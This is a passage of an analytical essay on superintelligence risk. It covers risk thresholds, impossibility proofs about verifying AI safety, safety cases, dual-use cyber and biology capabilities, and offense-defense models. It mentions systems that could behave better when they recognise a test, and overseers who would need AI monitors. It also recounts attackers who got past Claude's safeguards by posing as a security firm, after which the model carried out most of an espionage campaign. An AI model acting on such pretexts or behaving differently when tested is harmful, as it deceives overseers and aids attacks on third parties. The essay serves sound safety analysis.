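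Regulators can tolerate that rate because core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. A containment building can keep the radioactive material in, and the NRC's advisers wanted fewer than one core melt in ten to end in a large release. Engineers can then study what went wrong, whereas a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence might leave nobody to study it.

A limit for superintelligence would have to be stricter, but it is hard to say by how much. Risk analysts often use an F-N curve, which *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies to AI. The rule is F × N^α ≤ k, where F is the yearly frequency of an accident, N is the number of people it kills, k is a constant, and α is at least 1. Suppose a country tolerates an accident that kills 100 people once in a thousand years. With α = 1, k is 0.1, and the limit for an accident that kills eight billion people is once in 80 billion years.

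The NRC's rule for individuals gives a very different answer. It would allow a machine with a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone, because the machine would add no more to any one person's risk than the reactor may add to its neighbour's. The two limits differ by a factor of 40,000 because the rule for individuals ignores whether people die separately or all at once. Callan reports a similar worry about the NRC's practice of checking its goal for society by calculating the risk to an individual. Neither limit is obviously right for superintelligence, but a developer's promise of "acceptable risk" means very little unless she says which rule she is using.

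### Risks that repeat

A yearly risk limit has to state how many years it covers. If the risk in year t is p_t and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for n years is (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). At a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 63%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks never add up to more than 2%, so the total risk stays below 2% over any number of years.

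The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe for four patterns of yearly risk.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Always 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2 of that in year 2, 1/3 of it in year 3, and so on | 3% | 5% | 7% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

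If the yearly risk falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its starting level, and so on, catastrophe is still certain eventually, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. For people to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, the yearly risks must add up to a finite total. A government that only wants to get through the next few centuries could reasonably accept a risk that falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, though not a constant 1%. Lasting safety therefore requires the yearly risk to keep falling, and to fall fast enough for the period that people care about.

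The annual risk sometimes falls even if no one changes the system. Engineers might think there is a 10% chance that the repair system has a hidden fault, and that a faulty system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The risk is then 1% in the first year but only about 10% over a century, because there is a 90% chance that the system has no fault. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the system is sound. This is less reassuring if the developers replace the system every year, since each new version may have its own fault, or if a faulty system would wait for a good opportunity, since the early years would then pass without a catastrophe anyway.

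Total risk also depends on the number of systems. If that number doubles every year, the risk from each system has to halve each year just to keep the total constant, and fall to a quarter to halve it. A careful developer can improve her own system, but she can't control how many systems her rivals build or how well they build them.

### Whether postponing a failure makes it worse

These calculations treat every catastrophe as equally bad, although a more capable system can do more damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that for this reason safety measures can be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. Anyone who hands it to her may be turning a few broken bones into a death.

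Their argument about AI has four premises:

- AI will fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

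It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. For example, suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the death toll doubles with each year the failure is delayed. A failure in the third year would kill 40,000 people. If better safety postpones the failure to the tenth year, it would kill about 5 million. Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

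An optimist would deny that failure is certain, because if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, there is a 98% chance that no failure ever happens. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, so making failures rarer isn't enough. If the risk halves each year while the damage doubles, the expected loss is 1% of 10,000 lives in the first year, 0.5% of 20,000 in the second, and so on, which is 100 lives every year. The expected loss starts to fall only after about twenty years, when a failure would kill everyone and the damage can't grow any further.

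They doubt that safety can improve that fast, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Each step towards perfection is also harder than the one before, just as a darts player finds each smaller circle harder to hit, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. Even if safety and danger grow at the same rate on average, danger will sometimes exceed what the safety measures can handle, and the later this happens, the worse the result.

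These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain. The comparison with darts also assumes that safety is a tiny target. The target may be larger for a system that stops and asks whenever it is unsure, since it can avoid a disastrous action without finding the perfect one.

Someone who accepts that a failure will come could try to limit the damage, the way a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues object that this relies on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage takes more precision than causing it. They allow that it might be worth installing handles on the rock for the climber to grab as she falls. A hospital's backup generators and paper records are similar. They help in any blackout without making AI more powerful.

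Another objection is that the total harm matters more than the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes his first successful attack bigger, but people should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks will happen regardless. But they think that an early AI disaster might make later ones less likely, and that a good safety record might attract money that brings the worst one closer.

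So the argument works only if an early failure makes people stop or at least change how they develop AI. If they carry on as before, letting the failure happen has gained nothing, and by Cappelen and colleagues' definition it has killed at least 10,000 people. Their third premise is also false for measures that stop development, because a pause that people keep to postpones failure without making AI more powerful in the meantime. The argument is most convincing against measures whose main effect is to make people comfortable with building more powerful AI.

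### What the undecidability proof rules out

Setting a limit is not much use if nobody can show that a system meets it, and some researchers claim to have proved that nobody can. The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which means correctly telling, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

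The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume that there is a procedure called Harm. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms humans if T stops on I, and doesn't if T runs forever.
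4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T stops. If the answer is no, T runs forever.
5. This works for every T and I, so it solves the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so Harm can't exist.

For example, let T be a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century without finding one or proving that none exists. To determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous, Harm would have to determine whether such a number exists.

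It follows that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones, but it may still be possible to prove a particular program harmless. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, whose behaviour is easy to predict. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) similarly notes that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for some inputs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining powerful systems, notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

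Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, so that checking the machine would mean checking every program. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People can also follow any program with a pencil and enough paper, which doesn't make them unpredictable in principle. The reply seems right, because being able to run a program is different from running it.

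The repair system has to run other people's software to test it, so it can't avoid unfamiliar programs. But it could use a one-sided check, which allows a program only if there is a proof that it is harmless. Such a check need never let a harmful program through. Turing's result means that it will sometimes block a harmless one, but this matters only if people need the blocked programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues have a better objection on this point. They acknowledge that engineers can formally verify some programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but they think the restrictions this requires would make a machine useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering rather than a theorem. They also concede that people might get by with an approximate check, which at best would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".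 A regulator who already tolerates some risk could accept such an error rate.

### Newer theorems and their definitions of "safe"

Several writers have since offered other impossibility results. The papers by Yao, by Panigrahy and Sharan, and by Gumbau Mezquita came out as preprints, so independent specialists may not have checked the proofs. Older results also vary in rigor. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list the containment result as proven but mark the claim that AI is uncontrollable in general as less than rigorous. Even a correct proof applies only to "safe" as its author defines it, or to whatever concept the author defines instead.

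Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at the same time. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may say "don't know". It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. It is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

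The simplest version of their proof uses a program, G, that runs the system on the question of whether G will stop. If the system outputs "yes", G runs forever. If it outputs anything else, G stops at once. An accurate system can't output "yes", because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. So G stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can work this out, but the system can never give that answer itself.

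The sentence "Anna cannot truthfully say this sentence" shows a similar limit in people. If Anna could say it truthfully, it would be false, so she can't, which makes it true. Everyone else can point this out, but that doesn't make Anna less clever than they are. Likewise, a machine that fails on a few questions about itself could still be superintelligent.

Accuracy also isn't the same as safety in any ordinary sense. A repair system that gives an attacker a correct list of every flaw in a hospital's network is accurate but unsafe. Wrongly predicting that a program will finish, on the other hand, may do no harm. Panigrahy and Sharan say only that accuracy is closely related to safety in some situations. They prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers, so allowing for uncertainty doesn't avoid the result. But a promise to prevent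 catastrophe doesn't require a system to answer every question that a human can answer.

Yao uses a more recognisable definition of safety, in which a system is perfectly safe if its output does no harm for any possible input. Yao argues that checking this is coNP-complete, which means roughly that one harmful input would be easy to confirm, but no known method can quickly rule out all of them in the hardest cases. Yao also argues that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so a random choice would almost never find one. This doesn't show that developers would almost never find one, because they don't pick systems at random. Whole numbers also have measure zero among the numbers on a line, but they are easy to find deliberately.

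Zero harm on every input is close to the "no harm of any kind" standard, which no useful system could meet. Yao claims that the results also hold when a small error is acceptable. That would matter more, but a computer check of the main theorems was still in progress when the preprint came out. A result about the hardest cases also doesn't show that a system designed to be checked is hard to check. The paper's more persuasive argument, which doesn't depend on demanding perfection, is that as systems become more capable, people should tolerate a smaller chance of disaster from them, while the systems become harder to examine.

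*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) comes closest to addressing what people usually want from safety, which is that it should last. The paper defines an "alignment property" as a set of acceptable ways for a program to turn inputs into outputs. By Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which extends Turing's result, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that when a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can always tell from the current version's safety whether the next version will be safe. Adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor clever enough for the job would need its own supervisor.

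Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but holds that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. But a designer could let the repair system rewrite itself only when it can prove that the new version is still safe. The paper counts such restrictions as sacrifices, and the system would have to reject many harmless improvements that were hard to prove safe. It might still be far more intelligent than any human. The definition also covers only inputs and outputs, so the certificate would be the same whether the user was the hospital's engineer or a burglar.

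A simpler argument is that people can't predict a mind cleverer than their own. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict all of them. But a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict that she will win, and that she won't damage the board, without knowing any of her moves. To call a system safe, people need to predict that it will avoid certain outcomes, but they don't need to predict every step it will take. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still make it safer.

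### What developers can show instead

The most direct response to these theorems is to build systems that are easier to prove things about. CSER points out that researchers have verified an operating system and that engineers can write code with verification in mind. The repair system could attach a proof to each repair, showing that the program will behave as before except that the flaw is gone. A short, simple program could check the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the engineers wouldn't have to be as clever as the system that wrote it.

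However, such a proof shows only that the repair meets a specification. If the specification omits timing, a repair could pass the check and still delay a ventilator's alarm by ten seconds. A badly aligned superintelligence would be very good at finding such gaps. "Does no harm to humans" is also much harder to specify than "closes this flaw". Alfonseca and colleagues assume for their proof that someone can write perfectly reliable safety rules in a programming language, but nobody has yet done so.

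Developers can also test a system many times and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. If n independent tests produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure. By the same rule, a fleet of 440 reactors would have to run for 68 years, or about 30,000 reactor-years, without core damage to show from experience alone that reactors meet the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Testing cannot feasibly show that a system meets the once-in-80-billion-years limit.

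The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A system clever enough to recognise a test may behave better during it, and an attacker will choose the rare input that causes a failure rather than a typical one. This is why Brcic and Yampolskiy say that safety work seeks guarantees against an ideal adversary. A low average failure rate in tests is good evidence that failures will be rare with ordinary customers, but weak evidence that they will be rare when the system or a person is trying to cause one.

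Instead of waiting 68 years, nuclear engineers work out which sequences of events could damage a core, estimate the chance of each step and combine the results. According to the NRC, its advisers warned in 1987 that this method has limits, including poor data, an imperfect understanding of the physics and "inevitable incompleteness in analysis", and they wanted regulators to leave a margin for them. In a reactor, the sequences that engineers overlook are at least limited by what pumps, pipes and operators can do. A superintelligence might find a sequence that no human would have thought of, and it is hard to know how large a margin to leave for that.

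A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for the repair system might claim that it will not black out a city, on the grounds that it can't reach the controls of the power stations, that it wouldn't use them if it could, and that its overseers would notice an attempt in time to stop it. Critics could then challenge each of these claims separately, and the scientists whose consensus the Statement on Superintelligence demands would have specific claims to agree or disagree with.

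The "it can't" step is often the easiest to support for today's systems but the weakest for a superintelligence, because developers want such a system for what it can do. The "it wouldn't" step depends on the system's aims, which nobody can yet determine by inspecting a trained model. The "we would notice" step depends on overseers who may not understand what they see, so they would probably need help from other AI systems. That could work well if those systems are trustworthy and don't share the same faults, but the safety case then has to include evidence about them too.

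A safety case also holds only for the context it describes. If the ministry lets the system install repairs by itself instead of sending them to the engineers, someone has to make the argument again. A complete case would have to include the probability that an official copies the list of flaws or that a minister delays the repairs to spy. The NRC faced a similar problem with sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, and left both out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

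## Checking whether useful capabilities can be turned to harm

The NRC could set sabotage aside and still cover much of what people feared from reactors. Misuse is harder to set aside for the repair system, since a burglar could use its break-in programs as easily as the hospital. It is tempting to conclude that useful capabilities can always be exploited, and that a useful superintelligence therefore can't be safe. But people who say this may mean any of three things:

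- every capability has some harmful use;
- the harmful uses outweigh the helpful ones;
- every capability gives its holder an advantage over other people.

A capability can be usable for harm without doing more harm than good or giving its owner power over others. For example, somebody could stab a neighbour with a bread knife, but bread knives do far more good than harm, and owning one gives nobody power over neighbours who all have one too.

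### Why some harmful use is almost guaranteed

A system that is better than people at nearly all thinking should be good at planning a fraud or finding the weak point in a power grid, because both take thought. A developer could try to build such a system without any skill in biology, but if it understood chemistry and could read textbooks, it would probably learn biology quickly when asked. Training it to refuse harmful requests wouldn't remove the capability either.

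A superintelligence has harmful uses almost by definition. This tells us very little, since even a pillow can be used to harm someone. We also need to know how much harm people could do with it, how many of them could do it, and what would stop them.

Fire is a useful comparison because anyone can start one for free, and it may kill many people. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fire. Few people would conclude that humans should have done without fire, but losses are that low partly because Americans spend about five times as much on defences, which people have been improving for thousands of years. A society that had only just discovered fire would not have those defences.

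Whether harmful uses outweigh helpful ones can also depend on the setting. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument about when secrecy helps. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders, because its flaws are hard to keep secret and publication prompts programmers to fix them. An army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and learn little from outsiders.

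Claiming that a capability's benefits outweigh its harms also requires a way to measure them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things people may mean when they say a technology favours attackers, such as more frequent attacks, greater damage or easier coercion. It questions how useful it is to ask which side is ahead overall. For catastrophes, the worst case matters more than the average, because a system could have an excellent record of curing diseases until it helped someone cause human extinction.

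The claim about advantage fails in fairly ordinary cases. If the government publishes every repair, foreign hospitals that run the same software get the same protection, and no one gains an advantage. The government gains one by keeping the repairs, or the system, to itself. Whether that advantage would grow is a separate question.

### Nielsen's argument from understanding

Nielsen thinks the problem goes deeper than any particular skill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

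1. People want systems that discover truths about the world, because such truths bring immense benefits.
2. Helpful truths lie close to dangerous ones, so a system powerful enough to find the first will also find the second.
3. Someone has to decide which truths the system should withhold, and people disagree about this. Armed forces, open-source developers and people who value truth for its own sake may all want fewer limits than a company that sells chatbots.
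4. Those people can build their own systems or take the limits off existing ones.
5. Dangerous knowledge therefore spreads, even if the first system never reveals any of it.

Nielsen summarises the second step as "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", meaning that the same knowledge can be used for both help and harm. His main example is quantum mechanics, which contributed to modern molecular biology, materials science, medicine and semiconductors, but also to nuclear weapons. He argues that people could not have had those benefits without the weapons. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

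The example is convincing about knowledge but less so about what people do with it. Physicists could hardly have kept the part of the theory that explains semiconductors and forgotten the rest, but building a bomb takes more than theory. Nielsen says that there are fewer than ten nuclear powers, and suggests that a scarcity of materials may have stopped amateurs from building weapons. Governments have been able to restrict nuclear weapons even though they couldn't separate the useful theory from the dangerous theory.

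To argue from dual use to catastrophe, Nielsen must also assume that science will eventually uncover some cheap and easy way to cause enormous destruction. He thinks this is likely but admits he can't prove it. He reports a long exchange with an acquaintance he respects who thinks it extremely unlikely, and says neither of them could settle the matter with evidence.

Nielsen also thinks unrestricted systems are inherently easier to build than aligned ones. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal with a clear standard of success, whereas the limits on an aligned system depend on what people find acceptable, which keeps changing. This seems right, but the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, as Nielsen acknowledges, so only a few organisations may be able to build one for some time. How much his argument matters in practice depends on how long that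 period lasts and what people do during it.

### Whether alignment work speeds up the danger

Nielsen thinks the amount of power a system confers matters most, whether people or the system itself use it. In his view, alignment would make a superintelligence more useful to a dictator or a doomsday cult, and it also makes AI easier to sell.

Nielsen's evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept. Its success helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster,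 though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

The history is plausible, but it is a single case, and nobody knows how quickly the race would have started without that method. Nielsen's view of the market also weakens his conclusion. He says companies will always pay for the kind of safety that makes products sell, so one more researcher adds little. If so, one researcher who joins an alignment team also speeds up the race very little, because the company would have hired somebody else. This is a good reason to prefer other work, but not much reason to think the researcher is doing great harm.

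Nielsen doesn't want people to build unaligned superintelligence. He compares alignment to arm strength for an aspiring Olympic swimmer, who needs strong arms but will become a worse swimmer if she spends all her time lifting weights. His colleague Steve Byrnes objects that if a single superintelligence will dominate all the others, then aligning that one is the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be a means to making people safe, and that companies would still supply plenty of it.

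### What current systems can do in an attack

Computer security already gives some evidence about dual use, though existing models aren't superintelligent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 for a model that Anthropic had just announced. In one range, the model starts inside a company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

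Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, which simulated a network connected to industrial machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are few, so luck may explain some of the rise from three to six between versions of Mythos. Luck is less likely to explain the three successes on the second range, which no earlier model had completed.

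AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded both trends. AISI says that only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, so the tests can no longer measure the best models precisely.

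The ranges are easier to attack than real networks in some important ways, since nobody defends them and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Many hospital networks are probably weakly defended. AISI also concludes that nobody yet knows how the model would do against a well-defended network.

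AISI describes these capabilities as dual use. Anthropic gave the same model to companies so they could find and repair flaws in their own software, which is what the government wants its repair system to do.

### Refusing requests and restricting access

A case from 2025 shows why it is difficult to answer the dual-use argument by designing a system that refuses harmful requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in September of that year. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group backed by the Chinese state tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group used Claude, which carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

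Claude had safeguards against this, but the attackers convinced it that they were a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Real defensive tests would have looked much the same. A superintelligence might be much better at spotting such lies, for instance by checking whether the target had hired the firm. Refusal may therefore still work, but the case shows that it depends on knowing who is asking, and that a system which helps honest security firms gives attackers a reason to pretend to be one.

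Anthropic was able to disrupt the campaign because it was monitoring how people used its model. If a model is stolen or released for anyone to download, there may be no one monitoring its use, and people with their own copy can remove its safeguards. Refusal is therefore most useful when the developer still controls the system.

Developers can also restrict who gets access. In April 2026, Anthropic provided Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software received access. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.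 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a further expansion in October, with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

This gives defenders a head start, though perhaps a short one. Anthropic said at the launch that such capabilities would soon spread, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on AISI's first range. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that some sceptics find this reassuring, arguing that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and successful spies would not disclose what they had done.

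Restricting access also means that somebody has to choose which defenders get the system. If the government gives its repair system only to large hospitals, criminals may turn to the small ones. If it gives the system to everyone who runs a hospital, criminals will probably get hold of some of the copies or passwords.

### Physical inputs and practical skill

Some harmful uses need competence as well as information. Nielsen discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some with real scientific expertise. Its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, but none came close to achieving its aims. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

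*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this worry with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

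The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains the difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People may learn to handle cells better by watching someone else do it.

AI may still have helped in the trial. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. When they combined the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes no effect, but makes a very large effect unlikely.

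The main result is less informative than you would expect from the number of participants, because so few completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI could help someone set one up.

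The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about later models, or about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. A superintelligence might watch a beginner through a camera and correct each mistake as it happened, or direct robots instead. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

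Governments can also control physical steps. Nielsen mentions restricting the equipment for making biological material and screening orders for genetic sequences. A superintelligence could look for ways around such controls, but each one would still make an attack slower and easier to notice. These controls would not protect the hospital's network, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection, and already has both.

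### Institutions that adapt

Nielsen says the best reply available to sceptics is that people, through their institutions, have usually allowed new technology and then dealt with its problems as they appeared. They responded to the damage to the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and to the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They were slow to deal with asbestos and leaded petrol, but Nielsen accepts that for each such failure there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame.

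He also imagines asking people in 5000 BCE what would happen if everyone had a thousand times as much destructive power. They would probably have predicted ruin, because they couldn't foresee courts, elections and the separation of powers. Sometimes people act before there is any damage to repair. Scientists who had been working towards "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, publicly gave up the work after concluding that such organisms might spread unchecked. Their decision is an exception to the idea that people always pursue knowledge because it is valuable.

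Nielsen answers that institutions need time. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. If a superintelligence makes discoveries at many times the usual speed, governments may face several such surprises before they have dealt with the first.

This worry is reasonable, though the same system could help institutions work faster by drafting rules, looking for signs of an attack and testing thousands of repairs overnight. But some steps depend on people, who don't get any faster. A hospital still has to decide when to switch off its machines, and a treaty still needs governments that trust each other enough to sign.

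### When better tools help the defender

If everyone gets better tools at the same time, it isn't obvious whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) study this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* with a simple model of "zero days", which are flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't.

Suppose a piece of software has N flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find A and D of them. The expected number of zero days is A × (N − D)/N, where the fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds a share p of them, attackers can expect to have 100p(1 − p) they can use.

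| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | About 1 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools for finding flaws help attackers. Once both find most of the flaws, defenders have missed few of the ones attackers find. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern for invasions. An army can march around a wall that covers half the border, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

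The model gives some support to the idea that very capable systems could make software safer, but software can become less safe along the way. If a government improves everyone's tools from finding 10% of flaws to finding 50%, the number of usable flaws almost triples. The hospitals are better off than at the start only once both sides find more than 90%.

The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because if each side has an independent 99% chance of finding each flaw, attackers still have about a 63% chance of being able to use at least one. One flaw may not be enough for a disaster, since a serious attack often needs several. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) uses the costs and benefits of that operation to challenge the common view that cyberspace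 favours attackers.

### When access is unequal or repairs are slow

The figures in the table assume that attackers and defenders have equally good tools and make equal efforts, and that defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. If attackers instead find a share *a* of the flaws, and defenders find a share *d* and have repaired a share *r* of those, attackers can use 100*a*(1 − *rd*) flaws.

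| Attackers find | Defenders find | Repaired, of those defenders find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | All | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | All | 81 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | About 11 |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | About 50 |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | About 98 |

Restricted access aims for the first row, in which defenders have the better tools. The second row might describe a small hospital that hasn't bought any. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps defenders only if organisations invest in defence. A government could have an excellent repair system in the capital while clinics elsewhere still ran old software that nobody checked.

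Slow repairs are an even bigger problem. If defenders repair fewer than half of the flaws they find, then under this formula better tools for both sides always help attackers, whether the two sides start out finding few of the flaws or most of them. If defenders repair 90%, attackers still have slightly more flaws to use when both sides find 99% than when both find 10%. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that around the model's launch, 99% of the flaws it had found had not yet been addressed. If attackers had equally good tools, that would roughly match the last row. Programmers had had little time to respond, and they have presumably fixed many of the flaws since. Still, the figure suggests that AI can find flaws much faster than people can deal with them.

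The ministry's list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to a thief for the same reason. The list would be worthless if engineers repaired everything at once, but if repairs take a year, it shows him every weak point in the country, so he doesn't have to look for them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe make other simplifying assumptions, and not all of them favour defenders. They assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI systems, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders who repair quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody introduces new flaws, but programmers do so all the time. Defenders will keep their advantage only if they find and repair flaws faster than programmers add them.

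In some other fields, defenders may never catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. With 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, 20 missiles hit. With 1,000 of each, 200 hit. The ship can fire only so many interceptors before they get in one another's way, so larger arsenals on both sides continue to favour the attacker.

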